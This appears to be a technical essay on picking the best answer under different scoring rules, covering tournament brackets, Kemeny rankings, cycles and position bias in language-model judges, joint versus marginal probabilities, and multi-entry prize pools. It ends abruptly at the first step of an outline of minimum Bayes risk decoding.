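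The number of correct picks is a poor guide to the quality of the probabilities. In the two main tournaments, the expected numbers of correct picks under the Sagarin model were 38.5 and 41.4, and its brackets got 39 and 41. Under the Las Vegas model, the expected number was about 45 in both tournaments, but its brackets got 35 and 38. This suggests that its probabilities were overconfident, although it had slightly more correct picks than Sagarin over all 188 games.

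For a similar reason, *The 2026 NCAA tournament odds* (kenpom, 2026), a post on a college basketball ratings site, advises against judging a forecast by how its favourites do, since most systems produce nearly the same bracket. The post recommends drawing thousands of brackets at random from the forecast and averaging their scores, but this would reward overconfidence. If the favourite in a game really has a 60% chance, brackets drawn from a forecast that gives it that chance will be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while brackets from a forecast that calls the favourite certain will be right 60% of the time. It is better to score the probabilities directly, as Decary and colleagues did when they compared FiveThirtyEight with two other sources by log loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily.

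### When one result changes the odds of the next

The formula for q_r(i) assumes that i's chance of beating j doesn't depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Kaplan and Garstka call a tournament with this property a Markov tournament, and Decary and colleagues make the same assumption. It is convenient but not quite true. *Introducing COOPER* (2026), which describes the forecasting system of Nate Silver's website, Silver Bulletin, gives two reasons.

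A twelfth seed that beats a fifth seed was probably better than its seeding suggested, so COOPER raises a team's rating after each simulated win, and raises it more for underdogs. Injuries also last from one game to the next, so when COOPER simulates an injured player's return, the player stays in the team for the rest of that simulated tournament.

In the example of X, Y and Z, this can change the best entry. Suppose Y's best player has an even chance of being fit, and will play either in the whole tournament or not at all. With the player, Y beats X with probability 0.9 and Z with probability 0.8. Without the player, Y beats either with probability 0.2. The averages are still 0.55 and 0.5. But if Y has beaten X, the player is probably fit, so Y's chance against Z rises from 0.5 to 0.69. Y's chance of winning the title therefore rises from 0.275 to 0.38, and Z's falls to 0.215. The best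 entry now has Y winning both games, under either scoring rule. It scores 0.93 points on average if the final counts once and 1.31 if it counts twice, compared with 0.855 and 1.26 for the entry that has X winning both.

Only the formula for q fails here, because it multiplies the probabilities of events that are no longer independent. The dynamic program still works because it needs only each team's chance of winning each game, however those chances were calculated. A forecaster can simulate the tournament with injuries and changing ratings, count how often each team wins each game, and put these frequencies into the program.

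The frequencies will contain some sampling error. In the original example, where the two best entries differed by 0.015 points, 10,000 simulations would estimate that difference with a standard error of about 0.017, so the program could easily choose the wrong one. That mistake would lower the expected score by only 0.015 points.

It is hard to tell from results how far real tournaments depart from fixed probabilities. Ludden, Khatibi and colleagues (2020), in *Models for generating NCAA men's basketball tournament bracket pools*, found that between 1985 and 2019 the stronger seed won 71.4% of games in the round of sixteen but only 55% in the quarter-finals. They take this as evidence that a seed's chances against a given opponent should vary by round. But the draw brings different pairs of seeds together in these two rounds. For example, a first seed can meet a second seed in the quarter-finals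 but not in the round of sixteen. Fixed probabilities could produce the same drop if the later games were closer, so the argument from injuries and new information is stronger than the one from these percentages.

### Filling in the bracket from the first round

Most people fill in a bracket in the order of play. They pick the first-round winners, then the winners of the games those picks create, and so on to the final. A language model that writes its answer from left to right without planning does the same. This can go wrong in two ways.

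An early pick removes options before their value is clear. In the original example, someone who starts with the semi-final will pick Y, the favourite, which eliminates X. If the final is worth two points, the best remaining entry averages 1.19 points, while the best entry overall averages 1.26. Y is the right pick for the semi-final alone, but an entry can have X as champion only if it also has X winning the semi-final.

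A less obvious mistake is possible at the next step, choosing the champion. The pool awards this point for naming the champion, whoever the opponent is, so Z is the better pick, with a 0.32 chance of the title against 0.275 for Y. But having put Y and Z in the final, the entrant will naturally ask which of them would win it, and because that game is even, may well choose Y. With one point per game, choosing Y gives 0.825 points on average instead of 0.87. A model makes the same mistake if it takes the earlier picks as true when assigning a probability to each new one, because it then estimates a team's chance of winning the predicted matchup instead of the chance that the pick scores.

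Working backwards from the final removes some of these problems. Decary and colleagues do this in a method for people who enter many brackets in the same pool. It picks a champion, makes that team the winner of all its earlier games, and then fills in the remaining games round by round, so the bracket is always consistent. Ludden and colleagues compared random bracket generators that started from different rounds, because they expected early errors to spread through a bracket filled from the first round. They drew batches of 50,000 brackets for each tournament from 2013 to 2019 and recorded the best score in each batch. The version of their model that started from the first round was the only generator that never had the highest average best score, but no generator was conclusively the best in any year. Scoring the best of 50,000 random brackets is also very different from scoring one carefully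 chosen entry.

Picking the champion first can lower the expected score. With one point per game, this method selects X, the most probable champion, and averages 0.855 points when 0.87 was possible. The best starting point depends on the probabilities and the points, so no fixed order of greedy picks is reliable. The dynamic program also works through the rounds in order, but it keeps a value for every team that could win each game and doesn't settle any pick until it has compared all the possible champions.

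## Rankings, where pairwise beliefs can form a cycle

Rankings must also be consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C. A forecaster's beliefs about separate pairs can break this rule even when each belief is sound.

Suppose three runners can finish in only three orders, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each with probability 1/3. A finishes ahead of B in two of the three orders, so A beats B with probability 2/3. Likewise, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Picking the likelier winner in each pair puts A above B, B above C and C above A, a cycle that no ranking can satisfy. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace the observation to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century. The Marquis de Condorcet later formalised it as the voting paradox.

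A ranking can be consistent with at most two of the three links in such a cycle. The probabilities of the three links therefore sum to at most 2 under any joint distribution over rankings, and here they sum to exactly 2.

### The best ranking under each loss

The Kendall distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. It is the Hamming loss with pairs as the parts, so an answer's expected distance is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability that the answer orders that pair wrongly. The ranking with the smallest expected Kendall distance is the Kemeny ranking, named after John Kemeny, who proposed the method in 1959.

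If the likelier orders of all the pairs are consistent, they make up the Kemeny ranking. If they form a cycle, any ranking must put at least one pair in its less likely order. Reversing a pair whose likelier order has probability p adds 2p − 1 to the expected distance, so the increase is smallest for pairs with p closest to 1/2. For the three runners, reversing any pair adds 1/3. The three rankings that reverse only one pair therefore tie, with 4/3 wrong pairs each on average.

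Squared rank error adds up the squared differences between each item's predicted and actual places, so it penalises large misplacements more heavily. If an item has mean rank m and the answer puts it in place a, its expected squared error is (a − m)² plus the variance of its rank, which doesn't depend on the answer. The best answer lists the items in order of their mean ranks, because swapping two items out of that order raises the expected total.

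A top-place loss is 0 if the ranking puts the right item first and 1 otherwise. Any ranking that starts with the most likely winner minimises it. Under exact-match loss, the best answer is the mode, as it is for brackets.

These answers can be very different. Suppose the forecaster gives A-B-C a probability of 40%, B-C-A 35% and C-B-A 25%.

| Ranking handed in | Chance of being all right | Expected wrong pairs | Expected squared rank error | Chance that the top place is right |
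|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 0.40 | 1.45 | 4.1 | 0.40 |
| A-C-B | 0 | 1.95 | 5.1 | 0.40 |
| B-A-C | 0 | 1.25 | 3.0 | 0.35 |
| B-C-A | 0.35 | 1.05 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| C-A-B | 0 | 1.75 | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| C-B-A | 0.25 | 1.55 | 3.9 | 0.25 |

The mode puts A first, and A is also the most likely winner, but A comes last whenever it doesn't win, which is 60% of the time. B and C each have a 60% chance of finishing ahead of A, and B has a 75% chance of finishing ahead of C, so the Kemeny ranking is B-C-A. The mean ranks are 1.65 for B, 2.15 for C and 2.2 for A, which gives the same order. If A, B and C are job candidates, an employer who wants only the best one should take A, but an employer who wants a reliable order for the whole list should put A last.

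The Kemeny ranking can differ from the order of the mean ranks. If A-B-C has probability 60% and B-C-A 40%, A is more likely than not to finish ahead of each of the others, and the Kemeny ranking is A-B-C. But A's mean rank is 1.8 and B's is 1.6, so squared rank error favours B-A-C, an order that the forecaster thinks impossible. This happens because squared error penalises large misplacements heavily, and A comes last 40% of the time while B never does.

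### Computing the Kemeny ranking of a long list

A list of n items has n! rankings, which is 3.6 million for ten items and about 2.4 × 10^18 for twenty. The bracket program avoids a search this large by treating sections of the draw separately, but a ranking has no such sections because any two items form a pair.

Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, explains the difficulty with a graph. An arrow runs from the likelier winner of each pair to the less likely one, and its weight is the margin between the two probabilities. The Kemeny ranking corresponds to the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose reversal leaves no cycle. Finding this set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

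The problem is hard even when the pair probabilities come from only a few sampled rankings. Researchers have known since 2001 that four rankings are enough to make it hard. The case of three stayed open until July 2026, when OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found a proof that three are enough. Peters simplified the proof and wrote it up. Madarasi (2026) independently proved the same result in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*.

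Madarasi also showed that the problem is easy if more than two thirds of the rankings agree on the order of every pair, but hard if agreement on some pairs can be as low as two thirds. Above two thirds, there can be no cycle of three, because the shares of rankings that agree with its links would add up to more than the maximum of 2. Any longer cycle would contain a cycle of three, so the majority order is consistent and is the only Kemeny ranking. The example of the three runners is exactly at the threshold.

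Finding the best ranking is hard in the worst case, but short lists are manageable. A program can build the ranking from the top and store only the best order for each set of items placed so far, because the penalty for adding the next item depends on which items are above it, not their order. Twenty items have about a million such sets. For longer lists, *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2010) tests exact methods that can exploit other features of the data, such as a small average distance between the input rankings.

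When exact methods are too slow, a simple substitute is the input ranking with the smallest total distance to the others. *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation* (2012) explains why its total distance is at most twice the minimum. Let K be the Kemeny ranking and s the input ranking closest to it. The distance from s to another input t is at most the distance from s to K plus the distance from K to t, and the first distance is no larger than the second. The total distance of s is therefore at most twice the minimum, and the input with the smallest total does at least as well. Sorting by mean rank is another quick approximation.

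### Shuffling the list

When a language model ranks a list, the result depends partly on the order of the items in the prompt. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, address this with permutation self-consistency. They shuffle the list at random 20 times, keeping the instructions fixed, and ask the model to rank each shuffled list. The final answer is the Kemeny ranking of the 20 replies. They set the temperature to 0 because extra randomness in the sampling had little effect on quality.

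The Kemeny ranking has a second justification here. *An Analysis of Rank Aggregation Algorithms* (2014) describes it as a maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the order that, if true, would make the observed rankings most probable. This holds under the Mallows model, in which each additional wrong pair multiplies a ranking's probability by the same factor below 1. The joint probability of the 20 replies then depends only on their total Kendall distance from the true order. Unlike the argument from expected loss, this one assumes that the replies are noisy copies of a single true order.

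Tang and colleagues tested seven models on three sorting tasks, each with 100 lists, and the method improved on the typical single run in every case. They measured quality with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. When GPT-4 sorted ten arithmetic expressions by value, tau rose from 0.835 to 0.896, which means that the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from about 3.7 to 2.3 out of 45. For GPT-3.5 it fell from about 8.1 to 5.6. The combined ranking also beat the best of the 20 individual runs, by 1% to 12%.

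They also asked models to rank passages by relevance to a search query, and the method helped in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The gains were smallest for RankVicuna, a model whose training already included shuffled lists, and its scores fell slightly in two cases. This fits the explanation that the method works by cancelling the effects of position.

Twenty runs cost 20 times as much as one, but five runs gave 67% of the improvement on average. The exact Kemeny ranking mattered less than the shuffling. A much simpler rule, which gives an item 1/(60 + its rank) points in each reply and adds up the points across replies, achieved 93.5% of the improvement.

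*Sift or Get Off the PoC* (2025) notes that the whole list has to fit in the model's context, and that for 100 passages Tang and colleagues had to apply the method to one window of the list at a time. Newer systems are also still sensitive to order. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found that reversing or shuffling the candidates lowered ranking quality for all three models tested, by up to 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) instead presents a ranker designed to give each item the same score wherever it appears in the list.

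### What the consistency proof assumes

Tang and colleagues prove that their method converges on the true ranking as the number of shuffles grows. They assume that every reply puts some random subset of the items in the right relative order and the rest in random order. Each pair is then in the right order with probability at least 1/2 + δ, for some δ above zero. The probability that the majority of m replies has a given pair wrong is at most exp(−2mδ²). This shrinks to zero as m grows, so eventually the majority is right about every pair and the Kemeny ranking is the true one.

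Shuffling is meant to justify the assumption of randomness. If a model neglects the middle of the prompt, shuffling spreads that neglect evenly over the items. But it can't remove a bias that depends on the item itself. If a model is biased toward long passages, for example, it will rank a long, irrelevant passage too high in every shuffle. Most replies will then order the pair wrongly, and collecting more replies will make the majority more likely to be wrong.

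The proof also doesn't show that 20 replies are enough, so the support for using 20 comes from the experiments. If each reply has a 51% chance of ordering a pair correctly, a majority of 20 will be right only about 54% of the time, and reaching 90% would take about 4,100 replies.

### Cycles in language models' judgments

Many systems ask a language model to compare two items at a time, which makes each question simpler but allows cycles. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) counts these cycles with a classical method. In any group of three items without a cycle, one item beats the other two. An item that wins s comparisons beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 groups of three. Adding this up over all items gives the number of groups without a cycle, and the remaining groups are cycles. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce cycles in a quarter of all groups on average.

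Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare answers from groups of three other models, averaging over both orders of presentation. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of the instructions, with the highest rate when the three models were about equally good. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was 21% to 23%, only slightly lower than coin tosses would give. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports a much lower rate for a model called JEV, which compared every pair among 80 texts. Its preferences formed cycles in 639 of the 82,160 groups of three, or 0.8%.

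### Uncertainty or error?

Uncertainty alone can produce a cycle. A judge who thought the three runners' orders equally likely, and who picked the runner more likely to finish ahead in each pair, would produce a cycle without making a mistake.

The upper limit of 2 can sometimes rule this explanation out. If a model gives each of the three links in a cycle a probability of 0.9, they add up to 2.7, which no distribution over rankings allows, so at least one of the probabilities must be wrong. This test requires probabilities because forced choices count each link as 1, so a cycle of them always adds up to 3, even when the beliefs behind it are coherent.

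The most common error is a choice that depends on the order of the two options, which is easy to detect by swapping them. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models compare pairs of news article summaries in both orders. The preferred summary changed with the order in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt layout. The models usually favoured the summary next to the article. Among groups of three summaries in which every choice stayed the same in both orders, at most 1.7% formed cycles. However, only 117 to 365 of the 800 groups met this condition, and they may have been the easier ones.

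Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, kept the unstable pairs and counted them as ties. None of their six judges then produced a strict cycle on either of two collections of texts. Most of the remaining inconsistencies were groups in which A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. These needn't be errors, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

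Xu and colleagues found some cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's judgments even on instructions where all three of its preferences were stable, so swapping doesn't explain every cycle. Chawla and colleagues found significant inconsistency in seven open models even with the wording and order held fixed. If a model with a single ranking and independent noise usually chose A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. The models violated this rule too often for a single ranking with independent noise to explain. A mixture of several consistent rankings, like the three orders of the runners, often predicted their choices better, although the researchers note that noise correlated across comparisons could look similar.

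Such a mixture isn't always a reasonable state of uncertainty. When the models chose which of two American cities had more people, DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers fitted a mixture in which Denver, the 19th largest, was 3rd of 50 in some rankings and 41st in the most common one. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and distinguish it from mixtures on moral questions, where different rankings may reflect different values. Beliefs can therefore be coherent, and pass the test above, but still be badly wrong about the facts.

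A low cycle rate is also weak evidence that a judge is good. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a judge that picks a ranking at random and answers every pair accordingly never produces a cycle, but its next ranking will be completely different. They tested three small models on prioritising homeless households and emergency patients. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, while Qwen's rankings were the most stable from run to run. Step-by-step reasoning increased inconsistency in two other studies, although it reduced position bias in one (Xu and colleagues) and raised accuracy in the other (*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, 2025).

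Pokharel and colleagues also report that the cycle rate stayed about the same as lists grew, whereas noise that mainly affects close neighbours should make it fall. Their method can't test for such noise, because they made the shorter lists by drawing items at random from the long ones. Picking three items at random from one of these shorter lists is equivalent to picking three at random from the full list, so the expected cycle rate would stay constant for any judge.

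The final ranking depends more on which pairs the errors affect. JEV changed its choice after a swap in 11% of the pairs where it gave that choice a probability of 0.50 to 0.70, but in none of the 12,103 pairs where the probability was above 0.95. If those probabilities are accurate, most of its reversals add little to the expected Kendall distance, since a mistake on a pair adds 2p − 1. Brocai and Becker found that consistency on pairs that humans ranked far apart had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the final ranking. The overall rate of inconsistent groups had a correlation of −0.61 with accuracy, which was not statistically significant with only 12 data points.

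### Turning pairwise judgments into a ranking

Xu and colleagues compared every pair of 20 models and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength score and bases its chance of beating another item on the difference between their scores. The resulting ranking agreed better with human votes (Kendall's tau of 0.863) than a ranking based on comparisons with a single baseline model (0.821). When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank the items by total wins, which is also the order of their mean ranks. The method therefore suits squared rank error and can disagree with the Kemeny ranking.

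In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models rank one another's answers and combined the rankings with several voting rules. The Kemeny ranking had the best average Pearson correlation with human rankings, at 0.367, but Dodgson's rule scored slightly higher on Kendall's tau, at 0.370 against 0.362. The best individual model reached 0.313 and 0.291 on the two measures. Combining judges seems to help, but the gap between the leading rules is too small to show which is best. The choice of rule can still matter, because instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the item with the fewest first places, did worse than every individual model.

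Another approach is to remove the cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) does this to clean the training data for judge models. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) filters out cyclic judgments on the assumption that they are mostly random errors, but warns that filtering may discard valid preferences when that assumption is wrong. For the three runners, all three pairwise beliefs are correct, and removing any one of them would make one order look better than the other two, even though all three orders are equally good.

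## When separate probabilities are not enough

Marginal probabilities are enough to find the bracket with the highest expected points or the Kemeny ranking, because points and Kendall distance are both sums over individual parts. Other common scoring rules depend on which parts are right together. Under those rules, two forecasters who assign the same probability to every part may need to give different answers.

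*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters with different beliefs about a coin. One thinks each toss independently lands heads with probability 2/3. The other thinks the coin always lands the same way, with a 2/3 chance that it is always heads and a 1/3 chance that it is always tails. Both give heads a probability of 2/3 on any single toss, but they assign different probabilities to every sequence of two or more tosses.

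| Two tosses | Independent tosses | Same side every time |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| Heads, tails | 2/9 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | 2/9 | 0 |
| Tails, tails | 1/9 | 1/3 |

Suppose each forecaster must predict both tosses and wins a prize if at least one prediction is right. The forecaster who believes the tosses are independent should predict heads twice, which wins with probability 8/9, compared with 7/9 for one heads and one tails. The other forecaster, who believes the tosses will match, should predict one of each, which guarantees exactly one correct prediction, whereas heads twice wins with probability only 2/3. If the prize were instead a fixed amount for each correct prediction, both should predict heads twice.

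Exact-match loss can separate forecasters in the same way, as it did with the two doctors who disagreed about how often diseases X and Y occur together.

### Recommending two films

Wen and colleagues also give an example in which a recommendation system suggests two of four films and succeeds if the viewer likes at least one. Viewers are of two equally common types, and the system doesn't know which type it is serving.

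| Chance of liking | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type of viewer | almost 1 | almost 0 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| Second type of viewer | almost 0 | almost 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Type unknown | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Films 3 and 4 have the highest marginal probabilities, and a viewer will like 1.23 of them on average. But a viewer of either type has a 0.27 × 0.5 = 13.5% chance of liking neither. Films 1 and 2 have a lower average, 1.0, but a viewer of either type is almost certain to like one of them.

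Multiplying the marginals would rank the pairs in the wrong order, giving films 1 and 2 a 75% chance of success and films 3 and 4 about 85%. For a viewer of known type, the four reactions are independent. They are linked only because the type is unknown, so a viewer who likes film 1 almost certainly dislikes film 2. The injured player in the bracket example linked two games in the same way.

### F1

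F1 is a common score for sets, such as lists of diagnoses or search results. It balances precision, the share of listed items that are correct, against recall, the share of correct items that the list includes:

F1 = 2 × (correct items listed) / (items listed + items that truly apply).

By convention, an empty list scores 1 if nothing applies.

Suppose a doctor is sure that a patient has exactly one of three diseases, X with probability 0.49, Y with 0.49, or Z with 0.02. Listing X and Y scores 2/3 if the patient has either, for an average of 0.65. An empty list always scores 0. A second doctor assigns probability 0.51 to no disease, 0.47 to X and Y only, and 0.02 to all three. Each disease is as probable as before, but the second doctor should list nothing, because the empty list averages 0.51 and listing X and Y averages 0.49.

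Under Hamming loss, both doctors should list nothing, because every disease has a probability below one half. For the first doctor, that answer's expected F1 is 0.65 below the best possible. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* (Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues, 2013) states that minimising Hamming loss can lower F1 by at most 0.5 when there are more than two labels. The first doctor's case contradicts that limit, but it supports the paper's broader conclusion that Hamming loss is a poor substitute for F1.

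F1 doesn't require the whole joint distribution, however. For a list of k items, where k is at least 1, the expected score is

Σ Σ 2 P(item i applies and exactly s items apply) / (k + s), summed over every listed item i and every s from 1 to m,

where m is the number of possible items. For a fixed k, each item makes its own contribution to this sum, so the best list of length k consists of the k items with the largest contributions. The forecaster finds the best list for each k and compares them with the empty list, whose expected score is the probability that nothing applies. With 20 possible items, this takes about 400 probabilities, while the joint distribution covers more than a million outcomes. The formula also shows that an item likely to occur alone is worth more than an equally probable item that usually occurs with many others.

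Waegeman and colleagues developed an exact method that needs only this quadratic number of probabilities. In their experiments, it did not clearly outperform the other methods. They point out that it must estimate more probabilities than the approximate methods do, which can cancel its theoretical advantage.

### What errors in the joint distribution can cost

Wen and colleagues prove a limit on how much a forecaster can lose by using an inaccurate joint distribution. Let p be the distribution that perfect reasoning from the available data would give, and q the forecaster's estimate. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the gap between them:

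d = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), summed over every outcome y, with natural logarithms.

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the forecaster gives the answer that is best under q, then

expected reward ≥ best achievable expected reward − √(2d).

If d is 0.005, the forecaster loses at most 0.1 in expected reward. Because of the square root, cutting that limit to 0.01 requires a divergence 100 times smaller. The same limit applies to every reward in this range, including exact match, F1 and "at least one right", so a forecaster with an accurate joint distribution loses little under any of them.

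Accurate marginals give no such protection. Suppose the coin's two tosses follow the "same side every time" column, but a forecaster with perfect marginals assumes the tosses are independent. The forecaster then says heads twice, which wins the "at least one right" prize with probability 2/3. Saying heads then tails would always win it. The joint divergence is 0.64, so √(2d) is greater than 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

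### Choosing when only the marginals are known

A forecaster may have reliable probabilities for each part of an answer but no information about how the parts are related. Pittarelli (1988), in *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities*, considers an object drawn at random from a container. It is black with probability 0.7 and otherwise white, and a sphere with probability 0.6 and otherwise a cylinder. The probability of a black sphere could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, so each guess has a range of possible expected payoffs.

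| Guess | Payoff if right | Payoff if wrong | Range of expected payoffs | Expected payoff if colour and shape are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black sphere | 10 | −5 | −0.5 to 4 | 1.3 |
| Black cylinder | 10 | −1 | 0.1 to 3.4 | 2.1 |
| White sphere | 540 | −50 | −50 to 127 | 56.2 |
| White cylinder | 10 | −1 | −1 to 2.3 | 0.3 |

If the probabilities are assumed independent, the best guess is a white sphere. A black cylinder has the highest guaranteed expected payoff, because it is the only option whose expected payoff is positive under every joint distribution that fits the marginals. Pittarelli proposes a compromise between optimism and caution, which scores each option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest possible expected payoffs. The decision-maker chooses the weight.

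Learning more about the joint distribution would be better. In this example, also knowing the probability of a black sphere would determine all four joint probabilities.

### Prizes that depend on rivals

In a prize pool, an entry's value depends on the rivals' entries as well as the outcome. Take the tournament between A, B, C and D again, with one point for each correct winner and a random draw to settle ties. Suppose six of ten rivals submit the favourites, with A beating C in the final, and the other four submit the mode, with A beating D. The last column shows a smaller pool with only one rival, who submits the favourites.

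| Entry | Expected points | Chance of the prize against ten rivals | Chance of the prize against one rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats C in the final | 2.3 | 8.6% | 50% |
| A beats D in the final | 2.1 | 8% | 40% |
| C beats A in the final | 1.9 | 30% | 30% |

Against ten rivals, the entry with the lowest expected score has by far the best chance of winning. If C beats A, that entry wins outright, while the other two can only tie with rivals who made the same picks. Against one rival, picking the favourites is the best entry because there is much less competition for them. Decary and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Clair and Letscher that likewise found that the best strategy depends on pool size. The study also found that entrants in large pools pick certain teams too often, which reduces the payoff from picking those teams.

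An unpopular pick still needs a reasonable chance of being right. Picking B as champion would also be unique in this pool, but it would never win.

### Why several entries should differ

Many pools allow several entries per person, and only a person's best entry matters for the top prize. A second copy of the same bracket can't raise the best score, so a useful second entry has to do well when the first does badly.

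In one of Decary and colleagues' examples, A plays B and C plays D in the semi-finals. A beats B with probability 0.7, C with 0.55 and D with 0.6, and C beats D with 0.55. A correct pick earns one point in a semi-final and two in the final. The best single entry has A beating C in the final and averages 2.05 points. The best pair of entries doesn't include it, and instead has A beating D in one final and C beating A in the other. Separately these entries average only 1.95 and 1.79 points, but the higher of their two scores averages 2.83. The best pair that includes the best single entry averages 2.72. The first pair does better because it covers both results of the semi-final between C and D and the two most likely champions.

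Finding the best set of entries for 64 teams is much harder. Even calculating the expected best score of two given brackets took Decary and colleagues more than 40 minutes, so they estimated it from simulated tournaments. One method adds brackets one at a time, choosing whichever most improves the average best score over 250 simulations. They noticed that it picked each team about as often as that team was likely to win, but picked too many favourites in the early rounds and too many underdogs in the late ones. They built a faster method, PROP+, that spreads its picks in proportion to the probabilities and excludes teams whose chance of winning a given round is too low. On average, it matched or beat their other methods.

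A 2023 pool run by the betting company DraftKings had 12,605 entries at $100 each and a first prize of $1 million. Simulations of the tournament compared PROP+ brackets with the real entries in that pool. With 100 brackets, PROP+ had a 2.2% chance of the top score, compared with about 0.8% for 100 entries of average quality. Two of the world's leading sports bettors had chances of 1.83% and 1.58%. Ties counted as wins, which makes all of these figures slightly too high.

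The 2.2% chance also depends on using FiveThirtyEight's probabilities both to choose the brackets and to simulate the games. It fell to 1.42% and 1.27% when the researchers simulated the games with two other sets of probabilities. Under one of these sets, another entrant had a 5.79% chance of the top score despite a lower expected best score than PROP+. PROP+ is designed to produce a high best score without accounting for rivals' likely picks, so it can miss entries with a better chance of winning.

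Brill, Wyner and Barnett (2024), in *Entropy-Based Strategies for Multi-Bracket Pools*, simplify the problem by drawing all of a person's brackets at random and adjusting only how random they are. At one extreme, every pick is the favourite. In the middle, each team's chance of being picked equals its probability of winning, and at the other extreme every pick is a coin toss. They use win probabilities from the 2021 tournament and simulate pools with 10,000 rivals who usually pick the better seed.

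A study of tournament pools found that someone submitting several brackets should make them more random as their number grows. For a single entry, picking the favourites gives the highest expected score. But a real tournament almost always contains upsets, and with many entries there is a fair chance that one will predict many of them correctly. In a simpler version, where each entry guesses a string of random bits, the study also found that entries should be more varied when rivals' entries are more varied. A likely reason is that a varied field will probably include a very high score, which an entry close to the favourites can't match.

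These results assume that the entrant knows the true probabilities. One person's brackets may cover the same outcomes if they are drawn independently at random, so a coordinated set could do better.

### Do language models have coherent joint probabilities?

Good marginal probabilities do not guarantee good joint ones. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compared seven ways of training small neural networks on simulated data. All seven were right 79% to 80% of the time, and their single predictions diverged from the true probabilities by 0.122 to 0.130. For ten predictions taken together, the divergence ranged from 0.947 to 1.375. Performance on a separate decision task correlated strongly with the quality of the joint predictions, but not significantly with the quality of the single predictions.

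*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tests whether the probabilities a language model states are coherent, meaning that some joint distribution could produce them all. It treats each probability as the price of a bet and calculates the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book, and Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. In one set of replies, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of a stock's return, but assigned 0.8167 to the combined range instead of their sum, 0.7833.

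In the study, 15 models answered questions about 14 linked events for each stock, one event per conversation. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate on these events.

Andrews and Sarkar tested joint events only on GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model. Asking about combinations of two stocks' returns, as well as each stock separately, raised the guaranteed profit by 0.24 cents per dollar. Adding questions cannot lower this measure, so they also compared sets with equal numbers of questions. Sets in which the joint probabilities had to add up to a marginal were less coherent than sets with looser links, by 0.10 cents for two stocks and 0.21 cents for two days. The differences are small, but they suggest that the model's separate answers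 don't come from one joint distribution.

Asking about all 14 events for one stock in a single prompt removed nearly all the incoherence. This is promising for anyone who needs linked probabilities, but the researchers tried it only with events for a single stock on a single day.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found that forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search broke basic rules of probability. For example, a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% than by at least 1%, and a team can't be more likely to win the title than to reach the final. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' fact-checking answers were often inconsistent for statements containing "not", "and" or "or".

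Removing contradictions doesn't necessarily make forecasts accurate. Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model to reconcile related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each one. The model reduced contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, by 9.3%. Moving the forecasts to a nearby consistent set removed every contradiction but improved the score by only 2.8%. An untrained language model also removed every contradiction but made the score 4% worse.

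These accuracy figures are for individual events, and Andrews and Sarkar's joint tests measure only coherence, so neither study shows whether a model's probabilities for combinations of events match how often those combinations occur. The best answer under exact-match or "at least one right" scoring depends on those probabilities. Sampling complete outcomes from a model avoids incoherence, because the shares of samples containing each part or combination all come from a single joint distribution. That distribution can still be wrong about which parts occur together.

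## Computing a low-loss answer from a language model's samples

A language model has too many possible answers to list the probability of each, but a modest number of samples can approximate the distribution. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding treats each sample as if it might be the true answer and looks for the answer with the lowest average loss across all the samples.

1. Ask the model the same question M times, in separate conversations.
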